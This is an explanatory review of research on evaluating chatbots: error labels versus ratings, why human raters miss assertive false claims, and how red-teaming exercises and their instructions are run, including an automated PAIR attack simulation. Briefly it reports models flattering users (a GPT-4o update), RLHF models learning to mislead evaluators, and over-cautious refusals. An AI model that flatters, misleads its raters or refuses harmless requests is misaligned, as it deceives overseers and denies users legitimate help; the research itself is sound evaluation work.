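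Ten of the 16 labels describe faults. A reply can contradict a known fact, common sense, or something the bot or user said earlier. It can also ignore the user, introduce irrelevant material, repeat information, lack empathy, be antisocial or make no sense. The other six labels record behaviour that may be welcome, such as using a fact accurately or following up on what the user said. There is no label for missing information, which matters less in casual chat than when a passenger asks about baggage.

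In the first trial, raters had to handle between four and nine labels at once. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18, and the raters complained that they could not remember so many labels. Finch and colleagues then divided the labels into eight tasks of one to four related labels each. For example, a rater might check a conversation only for contradictions and repetition, or only for facts. Among raters with graduate-level education, alpha rose from 0.39 in the first trial to 0.50 in the next, though each trial had only four such raters.

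Before starting a task, raters labelled three practice conversations that the researchers had rewritten to include difficult cases. After each one, the software showed raters where their labels differed from the researchers' and explained why. The third conversation was also an entrance test. Raters passed if they made mistakes on fewer than three replies, or fewer than two for the antisocial and uninterpretable labels.

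Finch and colleagues tried three groups of annotators on five conversations, and only workers from SurgeHQ, an annotation company, finished in two weeks. Too few students took part, and too few workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform passed the training. The SurgeHQ workers, whom the company had picked for their good results on earlier projects, then did the full study at about $20 an hour.

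### Agreement

Two raters independently judged 100 of the conversations with each single-conversation method, and 50 pairs of conversations side by side. Alpha was higher for most of the ABC-Eval labels than for most of the ratings and choices. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023), the same three researchers report that alpha for the SurgeHQ workers' ratings of whole conversations ranged from 0.13 for grammar to 0.41 for informativeness. For side-by-side choices, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.51.

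Some of the labels' advantage may come from the training, which Finch and colleagues describe only for the label tasks. If raters had also practised on three conversations and passed a test before scoring "consistency" from 1 to 5, they might have agreed more on their scores. But ratings are harder to teach this way, because someone would have to decide that a particular reply deserves a 3 and explain why a 4 is wrong.

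### Predicting what users thought

Raters could consistently apply a label for something users do not care about. Finch and colleagues therefore tested how well each measure predicted the overall quality score given by the student who had held the conversation. They used the students' scores so that no one supplied both a measure and the score it was meant to predict.

Measures of empathy, relevance and consistency predicted quality well, and violations of common sense were among the best predictors. Within these groups, the labels generally predicted the students' scores better than the corresponding ratings did, and side-by-side choices did worst. Measures of factual knowledge predicted quality poorly, whether they recorded correct facts or false ones.

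### Telling chatbots apart

Developers mostly want to know whether one version of a chatbot is better than another. Four bots make six possible pairs, and Finch and colleagues counted how many pairs differed significantly on each measure. To be fair to the side-by-side choices, of which there were only 32 per pair of bots, they cut the other methods down to 32 conversations per bot. The counts at the 0.05 level include the following:

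| Quality | ABC-Eval labels | Reply ratings | Conversation ratings | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | factual contradiction 6, accurate use of facts 5 | informativeness 4 | informativeness 2 | informativeness 1 |
| Consistency | self-contradiction 5, repetition 3, contradicting the user 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotional understanding | lack of empathy 5, empathy 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Relevance | irrelevant 2, ignoring the user 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
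| Overall quality | no label | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The factual-contradiction label is the only measure in the study that separated all six pairs. At the stricter 0.01 level, it separated four, the same number as reply ratings of informativeness, while conversation ratings of informativeness separated none. The label and the informativeness ratings also measure different things. Raters score a reply as informative if it contains specific information, so a reply with an invented film date can still be rated informative. For relevance, reply ratings did slightly better than the labels.

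Side-by-side choices were also at a statistical disadvantage. With 32 comparisons and no ties, one bot has to win at least 23 for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level. A labelled conversation provides about 15 replies to count, while a rated one provides a single score. Those replies are not fully independent, though, because a bot that misunderstands the topic early on often keeps making errors. If the statistical test treats them as independent, as tests of proportions normally do, it somewhat overstates how well the labels distinguish between bots.

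### Whether the measures overlap

Sixteen labels are wasteful if several measure the same thing. To check for overlap, Finch and colleagues used all the measures from one method together to predict the students' quality scores. They then removed measures one at a time, starting with the one whose removal weakened the prediction least.

Together, the labels explained more of the variation in the students' scores than any other method did. Having 16 labels against seven ratings gave them an advantage, although the researchers chose which predictors to remove using a measure of fit that penalises extra ones. Most of the labels that mattered to quality, including lack of empathy, self-contradiction, repetition and irrelevance, added information that the other labels did not. Ratings of individual replies were similarly distinct, but ratings of whole conversations overlapped a good deal. This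 is unsurprising, because a rater who enjoyed a conversation is likely to give it high marks for everything.

### What the labels cost

Finch and colleagues used these results to choose a final set of labels. Applying this set takes a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 25.6 for all 16 labels and 19.9 for reply ratings. The comparison is a little unfair to the ratings, because nobody pruned the eight rated qualities in the same way. The final set also did well in tests on the same conversations the researchers had used to select it, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

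Rating a whole conversation took 2.8 minutes. At $20 an hour, judging all 400 conversations once would cost about $370 with conversation ratings and about $2,020 with the final labels. Finch and colleagues think conversation ratings may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality. They recommend adding the labels, or the few that matter for a particular project, to find out what is wrong.

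### Why false facts hardly lowered users' scores

The label that best distinguished the bots was only weakly related to what users thought of them. Finch and colleagues did not test why, but their results suggest some possible reasons.

One likely reason is that the students did not notice the false facts. Checking a claim takes time, and the task with the two fact labels paid raters the most, $1.96 per conversation against $0.44 for spotting antisocial replies. A student chatting about films has little reason to look up a release date. Violations of common sense are easier to notice, and those did go with low scores. Students may also have cared little about facts in small talk, since even accurate facts did not predict higher scores. Some bots also made few factual errors. Blender2 hallucinated in less than 1% of its replies, so most of its conversations probably contained no false facts.

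Passengers who ask an airline's assistant about baggage care about facts, but they also have difficulty noticing errors. If the assistant tells a passenger that the limit is 25 kg, the passenger will rate the conversation that evening, before learning at the check-in desk that the limit is 23 kg. If the airline tracks only satisfaction scores, a new version that invents more rules in a warmer tone could look like an improvement.

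Even users who suspect an error may prefer it to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people evaluate 18 replies each. Every group saw correct and hallucinated answers, and most groups also saw refusals. Participants rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers, but were more satisfied with them than with refusals. If the airline's engineers stopped the assistant from inventing baggage rules by making it decline when unsure, the hallucination rate would fall, but users might well be less satisfied.

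In the experiment, explaining a refusal raised satisfaction only when refusals were infrequent. Occasional refusals also did not make participants consider the remaining answers more accurate, so the airline could not count on its caution to earn trust. However, the participants were dealing with other people's questions, and nobody missed a flight or paid a fee because of a wrong answer.

Direct choices between replies can reward errors too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in a sample of users' conversations and found two cases in which the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes.

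OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update that flattered users. According to the company, the small number of users who tried the new version in comparison tests before the launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, but the company had not asked them to look for flattery.

### How far the results apply

Finch and colleagues selected their four bots in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The bots violated common sense in about 15 to 20% of their replies and ignored the user in about 10%, but these rates are no guide to current assistants. Because there were only four bots, replacing one could also change the counts of significant differences. For example, if two bots contradicted their users equally often, even a perfect label for contradictions could not distinguish them.

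The users were cooperative students making small talk. The antisocial label did not distinguish any pair of bots, because the bots almost never insulted these students. Finch and colleagues warn that similar chatbots reliably become offensive when users provoke them.

All the labels came from raters at one company, SurgeHQ. In their second paper, Finch and colleagues had other groups judge some of the same conversations, including students who had not taken part and three chatbot developers. The students who had held the conversations hardly agreed with the SurgeHQ raters about overall quality, with an alpha of 0.23 for ratings and 0.16 for side-by-side choices. Changing the group of raters mostly made little difference to how the bots' average ratings compared, though the developers saw larger gaps between bots than the other groups did. Side-by-side choices depended more on who was judging.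 The paper covers only ratings and choices, so it is still unclear whether the ABC-Eval labels would give the same results with other raters.

### Whether the ranking still holds

Annotators would probably also agree more on error labels than on ratings when they judge newer assistants. Deciding whether a reply contradicts an earlier one is a narrower task than rating a conversation's consistency on a five-point scale, no matter who or what wrote the reply.

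Error labels have a less certain advantage in telling systems apart, because it depends on how common errors are. Suppose two assistants have 480 labelled replies each, roughly what 32 conversations provided in the study. If one makes an error in 20% of its replies and the other in 10%, raters will mark about 96 and 48 replies, a difference that chance would almost never produce. If the rates are 2% and 1%, raters will mark about 10 and 5, a gap that chance produces quite often. To detect this smaller difference four times out of five, a developer would need about 2,300 replies from each assistant, or over 150 conversations of the same length, even if every reply were independent of the others.

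A single yes-or-no label per reply also works less well when replies are longer. The old bots mostly wrote a sentence or two, but a current assistant may write several paragraphs, and an answer with one false claim gets the same label as one with six.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the larger of the two most useful recent studies, compares preferences with rubrics for legal documents. A rubric is a list of specific criteria with points attached. These rubrics awarded points for things a good document should contain and deducted points for faults such as hallucinations and irrelevant material, so they only partly overlap with error labels. Neither study repeats the ABC-Eval tests on conversations with a current assistant.

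Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks, at three levels of quality for each task. They set the level by asking the model for more or less depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. Then 51 practising lawyers either scored the documents with a rubric or chose the better document in each pair. The study compared how well the two methods recovered the intended order of quality.

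| | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, all judgments on a task combined | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 min | 4.7 min |

Chance would give 50% in the first row and a correlation of 0 in the second. A lawyer's single preference was therefore only moderately reliable, but about 17 lawyers judged each comparison, and their mistakes largely cancelled out. The rubrics did little better than chance. When two documents were compared on a single criterion, they got the same points about three quarters of the time. Yang and colleagues also removed the deductions for faults, but the lawyers' results hardly changed, so the deductions did not cause the rubrics' poor performance.

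This appears to reverse Finch and colleagues' finding that side-by-side choices were the weakest method, but the better documents in Yang and colleagues' study were usually also longer. To measure the effect of length, the researchers rewrote the lower-quality documents to reverse which document in each pair was longer, and asked lawyers to judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the amount by which preferences beat chance. Without that share, preferences would match the intended order about 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. This comparison is probably too harsh on the preferences, because a thorough legal analysis may need to be long, and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

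The two studies also gave raters different kinds of comparisons. Yang and colleagues' lawyers compared two documents written for the same task, while Finch and colleagues' raters compared two long conversations that could be about different things, so they could easily reject a good bot because its topic was dull. The lawyers' documents were designed to differ in depth and nuance, which a lawyer may sense without finding them on a list, and not in their number of false statements. The results are good evidence for using preferences to decide which of two answers to the same question is better overall, but little evidence about which method is better for finding invented baggage rules.

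The methods also differ in how much time they take. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators either just chose between two long replies to a difficult question or also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Choosing alone took 419 seconds per pair, and doing both took 455, or 9% more. Most of the time evidently went into reading the replies closely enough to choose between them. In Finch and colleagues' study, by contrast, the final labels took more than five times as long as a conversation rating, partly because raters went through the conversation again for each group of labels.

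Annotators find it easier to mark passages they dislike than to apply defined error types, but they can dislike a passage that is accurate. Still, if the airline already pays people to compare two versions of its assistant, having them mark false or tactless passages in the same sitting would probably cost much less than a separate round of labelling.

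## Experiments on why raters miss errors

The students in Finch and colleagues' study hardly marked chatbots down for false facts, but nobody had asked them to look for any. Raters told to check for errors should catch more. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in two experiments with crowdworkers, reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*.

### How a general impression affects specific labels

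The crowdworkers judged single replies, not conversations. Each prompt asked for a summary of a news article, a description of a product or instructions for doing something. Four language models wrote most of the 900 replies in the first experiment, and people wrote the rest.

One group of raters marked ten types of error as present or absent: harmful content, bad grammar, acting outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request (which the study calls inconsistency) and self-contradiction. A separate group scored the same replies from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Raters saw two replies at a time. Four raters labelled each reply, and the most common answer became its label.

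Agreement, measured by AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Raters can spot a refusal immediately but may need a web search to find a factual error. AC1 tends to be high for rare errors, so 0.64 indicates weaker agreement than it would for a common error. By AC1's formula, a score of 0.64 is possible only if individual raters marked factual errors in at least 14% of the replies. Yet the rate in the combined labels was between 4% and 8%, depending on who or what wrote the text. Many of the marks must have come from only one of a reply's raters, and the vote removed them.

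Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the other group's overall scores. Refusals lowered them most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but they occurred in less than 1% of replies, too few to show whether people mind them. The estimate for factual errors may also be too low, because if the first group missed many of them, as the second experiment suggests, the regression treated many false replies as correct.

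The study also checked whether raters were paying attention. In some pairs, one reply was the same model's answer to a different prompt. For example, a question about making sloe gin might appear with a proper answer and a good explanation of how to mend a puncture. Raters scored the misplaced reply lower over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading the replies.

However, raters also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced replies. A true statement about punctures is still true when it appears under a question about gin, and the same models had written both sets of replies, so there was no reason for one set to contain more errors. Raters also had instructions to pass a correct but irrelevant reply on factuality and mark it down only for relevance. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of the whole reply, which then influences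 the individual labels.

Some raters may have used "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer". That would not explain the rise in marks for self-contradiction, though, since whether a reply contradicts itself does not depend on the prompt. Marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not rise, so the raters' general impression seems to have mainly affected the labels that take careful reading or checking.

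Checking for errors also influences the overall score a rater gives. When raters scored a reply just after checking it for errors, their scores followed the error labels more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list of errors. If the airline asks its raters for error labels and a satisfaction score on the same form, the score will partly reflect the airline's list of errors.

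### Assertive wording

If raters mark more errors in replies they dislike, they may overlook errors in replies that impress them. In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompts, telling the model to sound cautious and unsure, authoritative and persuasive, simple enough for a child, or complex like an expert. They also included a fifth version with no such instruction, for a total of 1,500 replies. A third group of crowdworkers rated the replies' assertiveness and complexity, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

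A change of tone can also change how many errors a reply really contains, so Hosking and colleagues labelled 300 replies themselves and treated those labels as the expert standard. The table shows the share of replies with each error, excluding refusals.

| Version of the reply | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
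| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

When there was no added instruction, the crowd marked about a fifth as many factual errors as the authors did. The crowd marked more than half as many as the authors in cautious replies and less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. By the authors' labels, the cautious version was the most accurate of the five and the assertive version was nearly the worst. A developer with only the crowd's labels would conclude that the assertive version was the most accurate and the cautious version the least.

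The percentages are based on about 60 replies per version, and fewer for the cautious one because refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. So 24.6% is about 14 replies and 12.5% is about 6. The crowd failed to mark most of the errors, far too many for chance to explain. The difference between assertive and cautious replies is probably real as well, but the difference between assertive replies and those with no added instruction could easily be chance. The full set of replies gives some further support, since the more assertive a reply seemed to the third group, the fewer errors the crowd marked in it, with or without a hidden instruction.

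The experts were the paper's authors, which is a weakness. They knew the hypothesis and could easily recognise an assertive reply, so they could have unintentionally searched those replies harder. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the crowd's overall error rate could be right only if most of the experts' marks were wrong, which is hard to believe.

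The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do it. They earned £0.60 for labelling a pair of replies, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time a person can look up perhaps one or two claims, and will probably choose the ones that sound doubtful, but few claims sound doubtful in an assertive reply.

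Lack of time for searching can't be the whole explanation, because the crowd also missed repetition, which raters can spot without looking anything up. The authors found repetition in 10.5% of assertive replies and 15.2% of complex ones, while the crowd found it in 1.2% and 3.2%.

Developers also train models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Overall quality scores in the experiment had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, so training on such scores could make a model more assertive without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with the same quality score, but the models also differed in many other ways. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of RLHF directly by giving people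 three to ten minutes to judge whether answers to reading questions and programming tasks were correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people approved their incorrect answers more often, by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

### Planted errors and the effort of checking

Researchers who plant errors themselves don't have to decide afterwards which replies are false. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, wrote two correct and two false answers to each of ten questions, and linked one of each to a source. For example, the correct answer for a user who likes hiking and Malbec wine recommends Mendoza in Argentina. The false answer recommends Penedès in Spain, where nobody makes Malbec, and links to a real page about wine tours there.

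Each of 96 crowdworkers saw one version of every answer and rated its correctness, their confidence in its accuracy and their satisfaction. They could open the links. Errors did not significantly affect confidence or satisfaction, even though they were meant to be easy to detect. Sources that were missing or did not support the answer made no significant difference either.

Łajewska and colleagues conclude that users cannot recognise factual errors, which is a little stronger than their statistics allow. Errors had a statistically significant effect on perceived correctness (p = 0.014, against the study's threshold of 0.05), though the effect was tiny and varied by question. The workers probably noticed a few errors on some topics and missed the rest. Those who said they knew a topic well were not measurably better at telling true answers from false ones.

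A second experiment, with 27 workers, used answers on debated subjects such as President Nixon's legacy. Some versions covered several viewpoints equally, while others favoured one viewpoint or gave only one. This time the workers noticed, and gave one-sided answers lower ratings for diversity and balance. The difference makes sense because a reader can see from the answer alone that it discusses only the damage Watergate did to Nixon, but needs outside knowledge to see that the sentence about Penedès is false.

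Checking answers gets harder as they get longer and cite more sources. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators assessed answers from four chatbots in three rounds over several months. They scored the answers on a long list of criteria in the first round and answered simpler questions about them in the second. In the third, the prompts asked about things that did not exist, and the evaluators only reported errors.

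The evaluators were academics who study communication technology and knew the purpose of the exercise, but they still tended to merge the criteria, for example by judging an answer's correctness by its depth. They also gave credit for length and for the number of references, sometimes even when the references were irrelevant or the links did not work. One prompt asked about changes to a UNESCO charter that does not exist. Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter but then listed changes to it anyway, and none of the three evaluators reported the contradiction.

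Oliveira and colleagues argue that evaluators rely more on fluency and length as verification takes more work. Evaluators and analysts described the workload as overwhelming, although the team cut the prompts from ten to seven and then to six. This account of fatigue is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The study had only three evaluators, and the prompts and forms changed in every round, so nobody can separate the effects of tiredness from those of harder questions. A proper test would give the same replies to some raters at the start of a session and to others at the end.

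### How much of the conversation raters see

Organisers can give raters less to read by showing them only part of a conversation, but this can also hide errors. Suppose a passenger mentions that his flight leaves in five hours and, several messages later, asks what it costs to add a suitcase. The assistant answers "€35". A rater who sees only that exchange and the baggage policy may well mark the reply as correct, because €35 is the price until 24 hours before departure. With only five hours left, this passenger will have to pay €60 at the airport.

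In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) varied how much of a conversation raters saw. They took 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another, and treated the recommender as the system. Crowdworkers judged whether a recommended film matched the user's request and separately rated the reply's usefulness on a three-point scale. They saw none, three or seven of the earlier messages. When rating usefulness, they also saw the user's next message.

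When the workers saw no earlier messages, they rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. Siro and colleagues think that raters give a reply the benefit of the doubt when they have no evidence against it. Raters would do the same with the €35 suitcase.

They also tried giving raters a short substitute for the conversation, either the message in which the user first said what they wanted, or a summary or statement of the user's needs written by GPT-4. Cohen's kappa was as follows.

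| What raters saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary of the conversation | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters agreed more about relevance when they saw more context, but they agreed less about usefulness when they saw seven messages. The earlier messages sometimes conflicted with the user's reaction. For example, a user might agree to watch a recommended film after saying they had already seen it, and raters then disagreed about whether the recommendation was useful.

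Raters agreed most on both questions when they saw the user's first request, which also took much less reading than seven messages. With only 40 conversations, though, differences of 0.1 between kappas could be due to chance. The study also had no ratings from the original users to check the labels against. The first request probably worked well because users in these conversations rarely changed their minds about what they wanted. In the suitcase example, it would not help if the passenger mentioned his departure time in his third message.

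The amount of context also changed the labels. Relevance labels given with no earlier messages matched those given with seven in 61% of cases. Usefulness labels matched in only 15%, less than the third expected from choosing randomly among three answers. An airline that starts showing its raters more of each conversation should therefore expect its measured error rates to change even if the assistant stays the same.

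### Which remedies work

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested several ways to help raters find false statements. In the first part, 475 crowdworkers did their own online research to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate. They spent about 2.4 minutes on each sentence, more than Hosking and colleagues' raters typically had for a whole reply. Their judgements matched those of high-quality raters 75.1% of the time.

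A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 workers per sentence, raised this to 80.6%. But for errors that most raters miss, a vote can do worse than a single rater. Suppose each of the airline's raters has a 30% chance of noticing a wrong baggage allowance. If three raters check the reply independently, a majority will mark the error only about 22% of the time, while at least one of them will mark it about 66% of the time. Keeping every mark and removing false alarms later avoids this loss.

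Jain and colleagues also built an AI rater that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. People working without help got 71.3% of those sentences right. When the researchers used people's majority votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

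The researchers then let raters see parts of the AI's work, in ten combinations. Raters who saw its explanation, verdict and confidence relied on them too much. Showing only the search results and quotations worked better on the difficult sentences. This helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If the raters handled the same 280 sentences, this implies they got about 85% of them right, up from 71.3%.

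As raters improved with practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the aids that steered raters towards an answer began to make them less accurate. Any aid for raters therefore needs testing again once they have experience. The results also combine accuracy on true and false sentences, so a gain does not necessarily mean that raters missed fewer false ones.

Access to sources seems to help only when it saves raters work. Hosking and colleagues told raters to search the web, but they still missed most errors. In Łajewska and colleagues' study, providing a link made no difference. Jain and colleagues showed people the relevant passages, which helped, at least at first. The airline would probably gain more from printing the sentence about checked bags beside each reply than from giving raters a link to its policy pages.

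There is less evidence that training or expertise helps raters catch errors. Hosking and colleagues recommend precise instructions, several examples and a selected group of trained raters, but did not test any of these. Finch and colleagues trained their raters without measuring how many more errors the training helped them catch. Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, which suggests that people can learn to check facts. Hosking and colleagues themselves found many more errors than their crowdworkers did, but they had a stake in the result. The academics in Oliveira and colleagues' study also missed many errors. None of these studies compared experts and crowdworkers on the same replies with the same amount of time.

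Organisers can also require raters to give evidence, for example by copying the policy sentence that contradicts a reply. This would at least make them look at the policy. Jain and colleagues cite related research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. But no study here compared raters who had to give evidence with raters who did not, so the effect on missed errors is unknown. The extra work could also discourage raters from marking errors, unless they must also give evidence for replies they pass.

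The airline can estimate how many errors its raters miss by planting some. It could change the baggage allowance in 50 correct replies, mix them with the rest and count how many the raters catch. If they catch 20 of the 50 and mark hallucinations in 5% of ordinary replies, the true rate of hallucinations is probably closer to 12%, assuming that the planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones and that the raters' marks are correct. The airline could then repeat the test with the policy sentence printed beside each reply to see whether the raters catch more.

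## How instructions shape a red-teaming exercise

Unlike annotators, who label replies to questions that users have already asked, red teamers choose the questions, so their instructions affect which faults they find.

### The steps of an exercise

The organisers begin by choosing which failures to look for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists questions to answer at this point, including which version of the system the team will test, which safeguards it already has, why one failure matters more than another, and how much risk is acceptable. The airline might decide to delay a new version if 40 conversations produce more than two false refund promises. If it set this limit after seeing the results, it would be tempted to accept whatever the number was.

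Next, the organisers recruit a team. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examines six exercises, which used hand-picked experts, crowdworkers, visitors to a hacker conference, or language models in place of people. Crowdworkers and visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two developers tested for six or seven months before a release. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals.

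The team's briefing usually states a goal, and it may also suggest topics or strategies and set limits. One briefing from Meta lists the kinds of offensive language that red teamers should try to get from a chatbot, but forbids them to use clearly offensive words and caps each message at 30 words. In another briefing, the AI security company Gray Swan prohibits destructive actions such as deleting data, and asks testers to record that such an action would have been possible. The airline might forbid its red teamers to use real passengers' bookings.

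Limits on time and conversation length affect what red teamers try. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* notes that some crowdworkers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. In one competition, entries that took too many messages scored zero, a rule that discourages people from looking for faults that appear only late in a conversation.

In many exercises, organizers ask red teamers to rate their own results. Meta's team marked whether each reply would be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. A red teamer knows what she was trying to achieve, so she may notice a failure that an outsider would overlook. She may also overrate her success, especially if her pay depends on it. Someone else should therefore judge the transcripts using a written definition of failure.

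Finally, the team reports its findings to the people who can repair the system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* recommends reporting at least the time and money spent, the results measured against the original goals, the repairs that followed and any other tests of the system. It also recommends establishing who is responsible for each repair and how they will check that it works. The airline's red teamer could repeat her six successful conversations on the repaired assistant. Someone should also check that passengers with refundable tickets can still get their money back, because repairs can make an assistant refuse legitimate requests. The paper cites research in which language models had become so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

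### How little the exercises have in common

Few exercises follow all of these steps, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argues that the practice has too little structure to reassure anyone that a system is safe. Some of the six exercises it examines had a single round, while others used early results to choose what to test next. Some had a specific target, such as national security, but more looked for harmful behaviour in general. Only three of the teams published examples of the failures they found, and none reported the full cost of its exercise. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the faults.

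None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold its model. The paper suggests that a company's own red team may never recommend this because of conflicting interests, while an outside team may recommend it but be unable to enforce it. Without clear reporting and repairs, red teaming could serve only to signal approval of a model.

The paper's survey of 104 research papers found just as much variety. Of these, 69 dealt with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private information, and most of the rest covered both kinds. The success rate for disputed harms depends heavily on whose definition the judges use.

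These criticisms rest on public documents, and companies may work more systematically than they disclose. The paper also acknowledges that all six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. This supports using red teaming to find faults, but it doesn't help anyone compare the results of two exercises.

Researchers disagree about what kind of task red teaming is. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial messages. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible messages, and judged it by how often attacks succeed and how varied they are. The other two, who had a background in language processing, saw it as using predefined labels to detect bad content, such as contradictions or hate speech. An airline that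 took the first view would keep looking for new messages that lead its chatbot to make a false refund promise. If it took the second, it would define a false promise and check how reliably its raters or software recognised one.

The interviewees also had trouble deciding when an attack had succeeded. Some models first refused a request and then fulfilled it in the same reply. Others answered a dangerous question with instructions that would not work, and one interviewee said this was a reason successful attacks are often less harmful than they look. Two interviewees were unsure whether a model's output of a singer's lyrics had broken copyright law. None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although one pointed out that only a professional can tell whether instructions for making a poison are accurate.

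Interviewees stressed that red teaming should cover whole conversations, because a model may resist a single message and fail several messages later. Yet 19 of the 22 had studied only single messages and replies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five exchanges in English. If the airline's assistant promises refunds only after a passenger has complained for a while, a single-message test will miss the fault.

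Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the counts describe academic researchers who build datasets. People who organise exercises inside companies may well work differently.

### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues reviewed the instructions in 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human red teamers and 190 with automated ones. They found that the instructions differ along thirteen dimensions. The last column of the table shows how they treated each dimension in a later experiment.

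| Dimension | Range | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Any harmful behaviour, or one area such as medicine | Varied |
| Length | One line to several hundred words | Measured |
| Examples | None, or complete sample attacks | Measured |
| Definitions of harm | None, or categories with criteria for each | Measured |
| Expertise | No requirement, or licensed professionals only | Fixed |
| Target and access | A chat window, or direct access to software that acts for its users | Five targets, same access |
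| Rules of conduct | A list of forbidden actions, or an order to ignore ethics | Kept from the original briefing |
| Role | Attacking only, or separate attacking, judging and reporting roles | Fixed |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no mark afterwards, or a score that guides the next attempt | Fixed |
| Format of results | Free text, or a set form | Fixed |
| Limits | 30 minutes to two weeks, or a maximum number of attempts | Fixed |
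| Timing | Everyone together, or each person in their own time | Fixed |
| Incentives | Pay and prizes, or an appeal to help make AI safer | Not applicable |

Instructions for people and for automated attackers differ most clearly in their rules of conduct. People are usually told what they must not do, while automated attackers are often given a role to play and told that no ethical or legal limits apply, probably because they would otherwise refuse the work.

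The researchers settled on thirteen dimensions by discussing the instructions, and did not measure how closely they agreed. Another team might merge some dimensions or add others. The review also depends on what organisers publish. Some keep their instructions secret to prevent misuse, and others mention an exercise without describing its instructions.

### An experiment that changed only the instructions

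Feffer and colleagues tested whether these differences matter by running a simulation in which language models did all the attacking and judging. They started with five briefings written for people by Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the Korean university KAIST and the UK's AI Security Institute.

GLM-4.7-Flash, a language model, rewrote each briefing to ask for one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of precision, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the general version named only physical harm, the intermediate one named loss of life, and the specific one added the example of instructions for making a particular poison. The same model then wrote 100 attacks for each version and improved them with PAIR, an established method that revises an attack repeatedly. Each attack went to five target models, and 20,812 of the resulting 22,500 attempts gave usable results. Another model,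 Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated the responses from 1 to 10 for how fully they complied with a harmful request, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

The success rates by precision were as follows.

| Kind of harm | General target | Intermediate target | Specific target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
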